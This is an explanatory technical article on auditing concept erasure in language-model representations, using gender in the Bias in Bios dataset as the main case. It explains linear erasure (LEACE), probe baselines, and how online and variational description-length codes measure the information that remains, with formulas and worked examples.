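# Measuring what remains after concept erasure with online and variational codelengths

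## Erased concepts, probes and the cost of sending labels

Concept erasure techniques edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute, called the concept, from them. A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input. For a text, it typically holds several hundred numbers, which other programs then use in place of the text. Interpretability researchers use erasure to help test whether a model relies on a concept, but its best-known use is making models fairer. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that builds a résumé-screening system and does not want a candidate's gender to affect hiring.

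After erasing a concept from a set of vectors, researchers need to check how much of it remains. They usually train a classifier to predict the concept from the edited vectors and measure its accuracy. They can also count the bits needed to send the concept's values to someone who already has the vectors. This count is called the codelength and is based on a few ideas from information theory.

### Gender in biographies

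Researchers often test erasure methods on the same dataset. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender that they inferred from the pronouns, a simplification they acknowledge. The task is to predict the occupation from the text. Gender is the concept to remove, and each biography's gender is its concept label.

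Deleting explicitly gendered words does not eliminate gender gaps in occupation classifiers. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then trained classifiers on the remaining text. The classifiers still recognised some occupations more reliably in one gender than in the other, and these gaps still followed the real gender imbalance in each occupation. For the neural network, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. The researchers compare the deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of candidates' shoes can still reveal their gender.

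Erasure therefore modifies the vectors. An engineer fits a transformation on examples with known concept labels, then applies it to every representation before use. The aim is to produce vectors that a classifier can still use to predict occupation but can no longer use to predict gender.

### What a linear eraser guarantees

The best-understood erasers protect against linear predictors, which compute a score by multiplying each number in the vector by a weight and adding up the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when such protection holds. Write X for the representation and Z for the concept label. No linear predictor of Z can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean vector:

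E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Because the predictor is linear, that average score is the score of the class's average vector. If women's and men's biographies have the same average vector, both classes have the same average score, so the predictor can do no better than giving everyone that score.

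LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the transformation that equalises the means while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W whitens the data by rescaling them to equal variance in every direction, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a two-valued concept, this erasure removes at most one direction. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to biography vectors from the language model BERT, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than always guessing the majority gender, while accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

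The guarantee has three limits. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it holds on the data used to fit the eraser and does not automatically carry over to new data. It also applies only to the population as a whole, so the means for women and men may be equal across all biographies but differ among nurses. Finally, it does not cover nonlinear predictors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) list LEACE among several linear methods that do not withstand a nonlinear adversary.

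A toy case shows the last gap. Suppose each biography is represented by a single number, with all men at 0, half the women at −1 and half at +1. Both means are 0, so the linear guarantee holds, yet squaring the number identifies everyone. A linear threshold also beats chance. If there are as many women as men, calling everyone above 0.5 a woman is right 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would output a constant when fitted to the same data.

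### Probes and the majority-class rate

Auditors look for remaining traces of an erased concept by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept label from the representation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how researchers have long used probes to study what language models encode, and notes that a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One common baseline is the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent class.

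That rate depends on the dataset. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports that 46.1% of a random sample of 30,000 test biographies from Bias in Bios were of women, so always guessing "man" is 53.9% accurate. *MultiContrievers* (2024) also uses a set of Wikipedia biographies in which 85% of the subjects are men, so a probe with 85% accuracy on that set may have extracted no gender information from the vectors.

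In an erasure experiment, the auditor hopes the probe's score will fall to this floor. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained nonlinear probes to predict gender from BERT vectors of the biographies. Accuracy was 99.4% before erasure, against 53.5% for a random predictor. It fell to 54.1% after the strongest version of their eraser and to 56.4% after KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method. They write that the closer the score is to that of a random predictor, the better the erasure "is presumed to be".

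Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe a gender accuracy of around 56% on the same benchmark as approximately random chance. But with a test set of about 100,000 biographies, the sampling error is about 0.16 percentage points, so an excess of two or three points is small but unlikely to be noise. Chance performance by a linear probe after LEACE raises a different problem. As He and colleagues observe, it holds by construction on the data used to fit the eraser, so it provides no evidence about new data.

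Accuracy is also coarse because it depends only on whether the probe ranks the correct class first, not on how much probability the probe gives that class. In a two-class problem, a probe has learned something if its confidence in the right answer rises from 50% to 65% or from 20% to 45%, but only the first change can affect accuracy.

### Alice, Bob and the price of a label

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces probe accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels. Alice has the representations and their labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the representations, in as few bits as possible. Any regularity that links the representations to the labels will shorten the message.

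Suppose for now that both already share a probe. For each biography, the probe assigns probabilities to "woman" and "man", so Alice can use short codewords for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels. Sending a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, a result that *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) traces to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. This codelength is the log loss. The true label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it probability 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 3.32 bits at 0.1, when the probe was confident in the wrong class.

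For n labels y₁, …, yₙ and representations x₁, …, xₙ, the message comes to

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits.

This codelength is the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training, summed over the data and expressed in bits. Only the theoretical length matters, so nobody has to build the code or send anything. A real code could match that length to within one bit for the whole sequence.

Two codes that ignore the representations serve as baselines. The uniform code gives each of K classes probability 1/K, so it needs n log₂ K bits to send n labels. For 30,000 biographies and two genders, that is 30,000 × log₂ 2 = 30,000 bits.

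The prior code uses the class frequencies. Its cost per label is the entropy of the labels, the average log loss of someone who knows how common each class is and nothing else:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

With 46.1% women and 53.9% men this gives 0.461 × 1.117 + 0.539 × 0.892 ≈ 0.9956 bits, or about 29,868 bits for the 30,000 labels. The prior code is thus only 132 bits shorter than the uniform one. (Bob needs to know the frequencies first, but telling him the number of women takes no more than 15 bits.)

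The uniform and prior codes differ in length on the Wikipedia set, where 85% of the labels are men. The entropy is 0.61 bits per label, so sending 30,000 labels takes about 18,300 bits under the prior code. A probe that had learned only the class frequencies would beat the uniform code by a factor of 1.64. The prior code is therefore the fairer baseline for measuring what information remains in the representation, and the saving is its length minus the length of the probe's code.

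### How much any probe can save

The saving has a ceiling, which no choice of probe can raise. Write R for the representation and Y for the concept label. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, for someone who knows the representation and the true probability of each label given it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split a probe's expected log loss into two parts:

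expected log loss = H(Y | R) + expected KL divergence from the true probabilities to the probe's.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures, in bits, the price of using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when the probe has them exactly right. No probe can therefore have an expected cost below H(Y | R), and the expected saving per label is at most

H(Y) − H(Y | R) = I(Y; R),

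the mutual information between label and representation.

An erased representation might reveal only which of two equal-sized groups a biography belongs to, where women are 60% of the subjects in one group and 40% in the other. The two gender labels are equally frequent overall, so their entropy is 1 bit. Their conditional entropy given the group is 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is 0.029 bits per label. Over 30,000 labels, a perfect probe could save about 870 bits. Guessing the majority label in each group would be right 60% of the time.

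Mutual information also gives the strictest definition of success. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* calls an erasure perfect when the mutual information between the transformed representation and the concept is zero. No probe, however complex, could then be expected to give a shorter code than the prior code. Even an imperfect eraser cannot increase the mutual information if it works from the vector alone, because applying a function to a representation never adds information about the label, as Pimentel and colleagues note. A particular probe may still do better on the transformed vectors than on the originals if the transformation makes the remaining information easier to find.

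The ceiling applies to expectations over fresh data. A probe can exceed it on a fixed set of examples if it has already been trained on their labels.

### Why the probe itself has to cost something

A probe with enough weights can store the gender of every person in the dataset. It then gives each correct label probability 1, so each label takes −log₂ 1 = 0 bits to send and Alice's message is empty. This would happen even if the vectors were random numbers, provided that no two were alike. But Bob needs the probe's weights to decode the labels, and he cannot train the probe himself because he does not have the labels. Alice therefore has to send the weights too, and they contain the label information that her message left out.

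Testing on new examples catches much of this memorisation, but not all of it. Voita and Titov trained a probe to predict parts of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo, and then to predict random tags, one assigned to each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Both figures come from test data, but many of the same words appear in training, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's tag. With the variational code, which also counts the bits needed to describe the probe, the real tags took 163,000 bits and the random ones 267,000.

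The most literal way to count a probe's complexity is a two-part code, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines as the bits needed to describe the parameters plus the bits needed for the labels given those parameters. A more complicated probe shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than its parameters add. With neural networks, the first part quickly becomes very large. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) calculates that a million weights at the standard 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times the uniform code for the labels of CIFAR10, a common image dataset. Even if a representation contained a lot of gender information, a two-part code with such a large probe would still be far longer than the uniform code.

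The online and variational codes both account for the probe's weights in fewer bits. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights, because Bob can train an identical model from the labels he has already received (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). The extra bits come from the early probes' poor predictions. In the variational code, Alice describes the weights only as precisely as predicting the labels requires, and the bits for that description count toward the codelength.

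## Computing an online codelength block by block

Alice can leave the probe's weights out of her message only if Bob can rebuild them exactly. In the online code, the two therefore make an agreement before Alice sends any labels.

### What Alice and Bob agree in advance

Alice and Bob both already have the representations. In the protocol from *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, they also share the network architecture, the initial weights, and the optimizer with its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Because training usually involves randomness, such as shuffling the examples, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* suggests agreeing on a random seed so that Bob's random choices match Alice's.

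The same paper requires an explicit stopping rule. If Alice watched the loss and stopped when it looked low enough, Bob could not reproduce her weights. Many stopping rules use a development set, a group of labeled examples kept out of training. Voita and Titov halve the learning rate after each pass through the data without a new lowest loss on this set, and stop after four such passes in a row. Bob can follow that rule only if he also has the development labels, so they must be labels he has already received or extra ones that both parties hold from the start.

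Alice and Bob also agree beforehand on the order of the examples and where to cut the data into blocks. The order must not depend on the labels. If Alice sorted the biographies by gender, Bob could work out nearly every label from the biography's position. Shuffling with an agreed seed avoids this.

Strictly speaking, the agreement also has a length. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) includes it in the total description length and notes that it is at most the length of the training program's source code plus the libraries it needs. Without this term, someone could write the labels into the program and send an empty message. An auditor who runs the same program on the original and erased representations can ignore the term, because it cancels when the auditor subtracts one codelength from the other. Choosing among settings also adds little to the codelength. If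 Alice tries ten versions of the probe and uses the one with the shortest code, she needs at most four bits to tell Bob which one she used.

### The procedure and the formula

Write n for the number of labels, K for the number of classes, and t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n for the cuts, which divide the data into S blocks. Voita and Titov's procedure runs as follows:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ K bits each, because there is nothing yet to train a probe on.
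2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the first t₁ representations and their labels.
3. Alice sends the labels from t₁ + 1 to t₂, using the probabilities that the probe gives them. Bob decodes them with his identical copy.
4. Both train a new probe on all t₂ labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They continue in this way until Bob has all n labels.

The online codelength is the sum of these costs:

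L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ) bits.

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and j runs over the labels of the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The first term is the codelength of the first block. The double sum adds up each probe's log loss on the block right after its training data. Alice and Bob need S − 1 probes for S blocks, because no labels would be left to send after training a probe on all n.

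The formula has no term for the weights because Bob can train each pᵢ himself once he has decoded the first tᵢ labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) points out that after the last block, Bob can also train a probe on the full dataset without another bit from Alice.

Large networks can give a short online code even though they make a two-part code long. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, the online code for the CIFAR10 labels took 45,300 bits with a network that reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 166,000 bits for the uniform code.

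Memorising labels does not shorten the message, because each probe predicts only labels that were not in its training data. Memorising the gender of the first 800 people does not help a probe predict the gender of the next 800, unless their vectors resemble the first group's in a way that correlates with gender.

In practice, one person computes the codelength in a loop, training on the labels so far, evaluating on the next block, and adding the result to the total. The units are easy to get wrong because most machine-learning libraries report cross-entropy in natural logarithms, averaged over the examples. To get bits, the auditor multiplies the average by the number of labels in the block and divides by ln 2, about 0.693. For example, an average loss of 0.416 on a block of 100 labels comes to 60 bits.

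Updating the model in blocks saves computing time. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes the purest form of the code, in which Alice and Bob update the model after every label. Retraining from scratch each time would take 1,599 training runs for 1,600 labels. Blocks reduce this to a handful, but the same probe is then used for a whole block, even though the labels already sent in that block could improve it. Marty and colleagues make their blocks grow exponentially because loss tends to fall with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 100 labels to 200 therefore changes a probe about as much as going from 800 to 1,600.

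Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared ways of computing the codelength for image classifiers. For the same amount of computing, a single network that kept learning as the data arrived and rehearsed earlier examples gave shorter codes than retraining block by block. Probes are usually far smaller than image classifiers, so the simpler method of retraining them block by block is still practical.

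### Rissanen and Dawid in 1984

The code has two origins, both from 1984. Voita and Titov credit it to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, who was working on data compression. Rissanen saw that a receiver who knows the rule for estimating a model's parameters can recompute them from the data already received, so the sender doesn't need to transmit them.

The online code is also called the prequential code, a name that comes from statistics. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, described a "prequential" approach, combining the words "predictive" and "sequential". This approach evaluates a statistical method by how well it forecasts each observation from the ones before it. The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* compares this with cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold out one part of the data and train on the rest. Neither method uses an observation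 to forecast itself. But in cross-validation, two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast, which cannot happen when each forecast uses only earlier observations.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes prequential coding as Dawid's sequential evaluation with the logarithmic scoring rule. This choice of score connects Dawid's ideas to Rissanen's, because the sum of a forecaster's log losses equals the total message length.

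### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 1,600 biographies, half of women and half of men, and splits them into blocks that end at the 100th, 200th, 400th, 800th and 1,600th biography. The losses below are invented, but they fall with more data, as real losses usually do.

| Block | Labels sent | Labels the probe was trained on | Log loss (bits per label) | Cost of block (bits) | Running total (bits) |
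|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 160 |
| 3 | 201–400 | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 340 |
| 5 | 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.15 | 120 | 460 |

The online codelength is 460 bits. The uniform codelength is 1,600 bits, so the compression is 1,600 / 460 ≈ 3.48. Because the two genders are equally common, the prior codelength is also 1,600 bits, and the saving over it is 1,140 bits.

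The early blocks account for a disproportionate share of the total codelength. The first block holds about 6% of the labels but accounts for 22% of the bits, while the last holds half of the labels and accounts for 26%. The first block also limits compression to at most 16 with these cuts, because its 100 bits would remain even if the probe predicted every later label with certainty.

With unbalanced classes, the online code also uses more bits than the prior code on the first block. If 85% of the subjects were men, the prior code would use about 61 bits for the first 100 labels. The online code would still use 100, so it would be 39 bits longer before any probe was trained.

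A block can even take more bits than it would under the uniform code. A large probe trained on 100 examples may overfit and make confident mistakes, and each true label to which it gives a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. If the second block had taken 1.5 bits per label instead of 0.6, the total would have been 550 bits, and later blocks would have had to offset the excess. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* calls this the catch-up phenomenon and found it on CIFAR10. One network's codelength per label fell below the uniform code's after 1,000 images, but its cumulative codelength did so only after 5,000. As a remedy, the paper switches between models as the data grow, for example between copies of one network that stopped training at different times.

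### The area under the learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of training examples. For the online code, the natural measure of performance is log loss. In the worked example, the curve is a staircase that starts at 1 bit per label and steps down to 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. Each step is as wide as its block, so the area under it is the number of labels in the block times the bits per label, which is the block's codelength. The area under the whole staircase is the total codelength of 460 bits.

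Voita and Titov relate the online code to the area under the learning curve, with accuracy as their measure of quality. The relation is exact for log loss but looser for accuracy, which ignores how much probability the probe gave each label.

The codelength is the area under the loss curve, so it measures how quickly a probe learns as well as how well it does in the end. Suppose a second set of vectors gives losses of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.15 on the same four blocks. The total is now 100 + 95 + 170 + 240 + 120 = 725 bits, and compression drops to 2.21. An auditor who tested only the last probe would find no difference between the two sets, because both reach 0.15 bits per label. The extra 265 bits all come from the middle blocks. Gender is as predictable from the second set as from the first with 800 training examples, but much harder to predict with 200 or 400.

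Voita and Titov call this the "amount of effort" needed to reach a given quality. In their view, a strong regularity is visible in a small part of the data, and the probe can then use it to shorten the rest of the message.

### Splitting the total into data and model

The online code never charges for the probe as a separate item, but Voita and Titov show how to estimate that charge afterwards. Train one more probe on all n labels and compute its cross-entropy on those same labels. This is what Alice would pay if Bob already had the final weights. The online codelength is what she pays when he does not, so the difference serves as the cost of the model:

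model part = L_online − L_final, where L_final = −Σ log₂ p_n(yⱼ | xⱼ).

Here p_n is the probe trained on the full dataset, and the sum runs over all n labels. If that probe had an average loss of 0.10 bits per label in the worked example, L_final would be 160 bits. The 460 bits would then divide into 160 for the data and 300 for the model.

The split is easy to see on the learning curve. Marty and colleagues draw a horizontal line at the final probe's loss and treat the area between the curve and the line as the length of the model's description. By this measure, a simple model is one that can be learned from few examples.

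How to divide the codelength between model and data is less clear. L_final is computed on labels that the probe has already trained on, so a probe large enough to memorise all 1,600 would bring it close to zero, and nearly all of the 460 bits would count as model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* explains that the excess description length subtracts the loss on separate test data instead. If the final probe's loss on new biographies were 0.15 bits per label, the data part would be 240 bits and the model part 220. The total is 460 bits under either convention, so it is the safer figure to compare across representations.

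*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* also gives the subtraction some theoretical support. It proves that, on average, the difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided the network fits its training labels closely enough and has not simply memorised them. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10, the difference correlated with the gap between training loss and test loss at 0.92.

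The proof does not cover networks that underfit. Three networks trained on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had training accuracies below 25%, and for them the difference was negative, which is impossible for a length. Audits of erased representations can run into the same problem, because a small probe may be unable to fit even its training labels if the eraser has worked well. The model part is then a poor measure of the probe's complexity.

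### Real tags against random tags

Voita and Titov proposed codelengths to address a general problem with probing. A probe can be accurate because the representation encodes a property, or because the probe has memorised the answers. To tell the two apart, John Hewitt and Percy Liang had introduced control tasks in 2019. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. Nothing in the language links the word to its tag, so a probe can learn the pairing only by memorising it.

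The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English sentences, and had 45 tags and 950,028 training words. Voita and Titov computed online codelengths for both sets of tags at each of ELMo's three layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online codelength, real tags (bits) | Online codelength, random tags (bits) |
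|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is 1.75 times as long, at 0.32 bits per word against 0.18. Compression relative to the uniform code is 16.87 for the random tags and 29.5 for the real ones. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried.

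The learning curves explain the disagreement. Voita (2020) writes that a probe can learn the real tags from a small amount of data but needs a large dataset to memorise the random ones well. One word's random tag gives no information about any other word's, so the early blocks of the random-tag code take many bits, however good the final probe is. When Voita and Titov split their codelengths into data and model parts, the model part was several times larger for the random tags than for the real ones.

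At the upper layers, the real tags are easier than the random tags by both accuracy and codelength. The vectors at these layers also reflect the surrounding sentence, which helps with the real tags because a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. This context doesn't help with the random tags, and it makes the word harder to recognise. Accuracy still understates the difference. At layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real tags.

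Voita and Titov conclude from the layer 0 result that codelength is correct and accuracy is not. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether ELMo has learned grammar, but accuracy is not wrong at layer 0 as a measure of how much information the vectors contain. Each word has a single vector at that layer and a single random tag, so the vector fully determines the random tag as long as no two words share a vector. It does not determine the real tag of a word like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. The longer code for the random tags reflects the difficulty of extracting the information. This distinction matters for erasure because a concept label that a probe can recover only by slow memorisation takes many bits to encode but is still recoverable.

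The experiment kept the vectors fixed and changed the labels, so it did not test erasure. An auditor compares two versions of the vectors on the same labels. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to such an audit. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and probed both versions of the model for the same labels. In one task, coreference, the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, so there are two classes, as there are for gender in Bias in Bios. At layer 1, randomizing the weights lowered coreference accuracy by about two points, from 92.9% to 90.7%, and raised the online codelength from 51,000 to 65,000 bits. For part-of-speech tags, accuracy also fell by about two points, from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the codelength rose by half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. However, random weights degrade the vectors in general, while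 an eraser tries to remove a single concept and leave everything else in place.

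## Computing a variational codelength

Like the two-part code, the variational code sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, but it sends different weights with different precision.

### The waste in a fixed precision

To send the weights of a trained probe, Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights that does not depend on the labels. They also agree on a step size ε, and Alice rounds each of the m weights to the nearest step. Voita and Titov write the total cost of the weights θ and the labels as

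L_two-part = −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits.

Halving the step adds one bit per weight, even where the extra precision is unnecessary. A linear probe that predicts gender from vectors of 768 numbers has 769 weights, counting the constant term. At 32 bits each, they take 24,608 bits. The prior code for 30,000 biographies takes about 29,868 bits, so even if the probe predicted every label with certainty, the two-part code would save only 5,260 bits.

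Most of those digits are useless because n labels determine a weight only to within a margin proportional to 1/√n, and finer digits barely change the log loss. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) gives the resulting rule that the p weights of a simple probe take about (p/2) log₂ n bits. For the linear probe, that is 5,700 bits, or 7.4 bits per weight. In a larger network, even this is more than necessary, because many weights could change a lot without affecting the predictions.

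### A distribution for every weight

The variational code replaces each weight with a distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. A wide curve means that the exact value matters little. If β is the distribution over all the weights together, the codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)] bits,

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the expected log loss on the labels.

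When the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀, a single weight costs

log₂(σ₀/s) + (s² + μ² − σ₀²) / (2σ₀² ln 2) bits.

With σ₀ = 1, a weight with mean 0.5 adds 6.1 bits to the codelength if s is 0.01 and 0.64 bits if s is 0.5. A weight whose distribution equals the prior adds 0 bits.

### The bits-back argument

The argument for the formula goes back to a 1993 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp. Suppose Alice has a second, unrelated message for Bob, already compressed so that it looks like random bits.

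1. Alice trains β on the labels and draws one set of weights θ from it, with a very small step ε. Instead of rolling dice, she lets the bits of the second message decide the draw. This uses up −log₂(β(θ) εᵐ) of them.
2. She sends θ to Bob using the prior, which costs −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) bits.
3. She sends the labels using the probe with weights θ.
4. Bob decodes the weights and then the labels. He now has all the data that Alice trained on, so he repeats her training and gets the same β. From β and θ he works out which bits decided the draw, and so recovers that part of the second message.

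The bits that Bob recovers don't count toward the codelength, so we subtract them from the bits Alice uses to send the weights. This cancels ε and leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)). Its average over draws from β is the KL divergence in the formula. Bob recovers more bits when β is wider.

An auditor only has to compute the length, so no second message is needed. In practice, though, weights can be sent at roughly this length. Lin, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2023) study a method that compresses a neural network by encoding one random draw of its weights, with a codelength governed by the KL divergence.

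Any β gives a valid code, and training adjusts β to shorten it. The best β is the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated with the labels. The posterior of a neural network is too complicated to compute, so researchers use independent Gaussians or something similar instead. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* shows that the resulting code is longer than the posterior's by the KL divergence between the chosen distribution and the posterior.

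### Training a variational probe

The codelength is itself the training loss. The auditor gives each weight two trainable numbers, a mean and a variance, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each batch of examples, draw every weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times random noise, and compute the log loss.
2. Add the KL term and adjust the means and variances by gradient descent. The KL term counts once for the whole dataset, so if the log loss is an average per label, divide the KL term by n.
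3. After training, average the total log loss on all n labels over several draws of the weights, add the full KL term, and convert the sum to bits.

The last step uses the training labels because those are the labels Alice sends. It also uses random draws of the weights because the formula contains the expected loss, which differs from the loss at the mean weights.

Voita and Titov built their probes from layers that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling described in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017). In these layers, each input has a random scale that multiplies all the weights attached to it. The sparsity-inducing prior on the scales favours values near zero but allows a few large ones. If the noise in a scale is much larger than its mean, the input contributes nothing reliable, and the auditor can delete the input and all its weights.

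Such a probe starts with a long codelength. In their published code for these layers (*BayesianLayers.py*), Ullrich and Louizos (2017) set the initial standard deviations to about 0.011, which comes to nearly 6 bits per weight. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe had about 2.07 million weights, so at that starting point the weights would take about 12 million bits, compared with about 5 million for the uniform code. Training has to remove almost all of those 12 million bits. Voita and Titov trained for 200 passes through the data without lowering the learning rate, because pruning takes a long time. Louizos and colleagues also recommend "warm-up", which phases in the KL term gradually so that training does not settle early on a bad solution.

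### What survives pruning

The size of the pruned probe also indicates how hard the labels are to extract. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The last column gives the sizes that remained after training on the real or the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Tags | Variational codelength (bits) | Accuracy of variational probe | Units kept |
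|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 163,000 | 93.5% | 406-33-49 |
| 0 | random | 267,000 | 96.3% | 427-214-137 |
| 1 | real | 85,000 | 97.7% | 664-55-35 |
| 1 | random | 470,000 | 92.2% | 824-272-260 |
| 2 | real | 103,000 | 97.3% | 750-75-41 |
| 2 | random | 612,000 | 88.7% | 815-308-481 |

At layer 0, the two probes kept a similar number of inputs, but the one for random tags kept far more hidden units. Multiplying the layer sizes gives about 17,000 surviving weights for the real tags and 127,000 for the random ones. A small network can encode a rule that holds across words, but memorizing arbitrary word–tag pairs takes a larger one.

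The unit counts are only a rough guide because they depend on the prior. Louizos and colleagues tried two sparsity-inducing priors on the same digit-recognition network, which started with 784-300-100 units in its layers. One prior left 278-98-13 units and the other left 311-86-14.

### Where the two codes agree and disagree

On these tags, the online codelengths are 6% to 17% longer than the variational ones, and both codes rank the three layers in the same order. Voita and Titov call this agreement surprising, because two years earlier *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* had found that the two codes disagree on images.

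The best variational code for the CIFAR10 labels took 89,000 bits, about twice the online code's 45,300. For the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the variational code took about 24,000 bits and the online code took 4,100. The variational code was also shortest for small networks that predicted poorly. The network with the shortest variational code on CIFAR10 classified 61.6% of test images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the network used in the online code.

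*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* does not settle the cause but suggests three possibilities. Training may not have found the best β, independent Gaussians may be too crude an approximation to the posterior, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the online code. The choice of prior seemed less important, since Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results. Voita and Titov suspect that the cause is the particular variational method. Their probes also had an easier task than the image networks, because ELMo had already processed the text.

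There is a theoretical reason not to expect the online and variational codelengths to be equal. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* relates the online code's extra length to the length of a description of the trained weights, using as the prior the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces on those inputs. The variational code uses a generic prior that the auditor picks, and the same weights may take many more bits to describe under it.

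The two codes also disagree in Voita and Titov's results on the coreference task. For ELMo's layer 2, the online code took 55,000 bits with the trained model and 65,000 with the randomised one. The variational code reversed the order, taking 56,800 and 54,300 bits, apparently because the variational probe missed information in the trained model's vectors that an ordinary probe could find. On those vectors, an ordinary probe reached 92.2% accuracy, but the variational probe reached only 90.3%, no better than on the randomised model.

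### What a successful erasure should look like

None of these experiments used erased representations, so they don't show how erasure affects the variational codelength. The closest substitute is an experiment in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, which trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST images, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With the true labels, the variational code was shorter than the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the codelength settled at the uniform code's length and the weights held no information. Ordinary training would have let the same network memorise the random labels.

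By the same logic, any bits used to read perfectly erased vectors are wasted, so the best β moves back towards the prior. The probe still has to learn the class frequencies through its constant term, but that takes only a few bits, and the total approaches the length of the prior code.

How close it gets depends on the prior over the weights. If weights drawn from the prior produce confident guesses, many of those guesses would be wrong, so returning all the way to the prior would lengthen the code. Training must then hold the weights near zero, and that precision adds bits. For the linear probe with 30,000 labels and inputs rescaled to unit variance, a rough calculation puts the addition at 4,900 bits if σ₀ is 1 and 1,700 bits if σ₀ is 0.05. In both cases the variational code would be longer than the prior code, even though the erasure was perfect.

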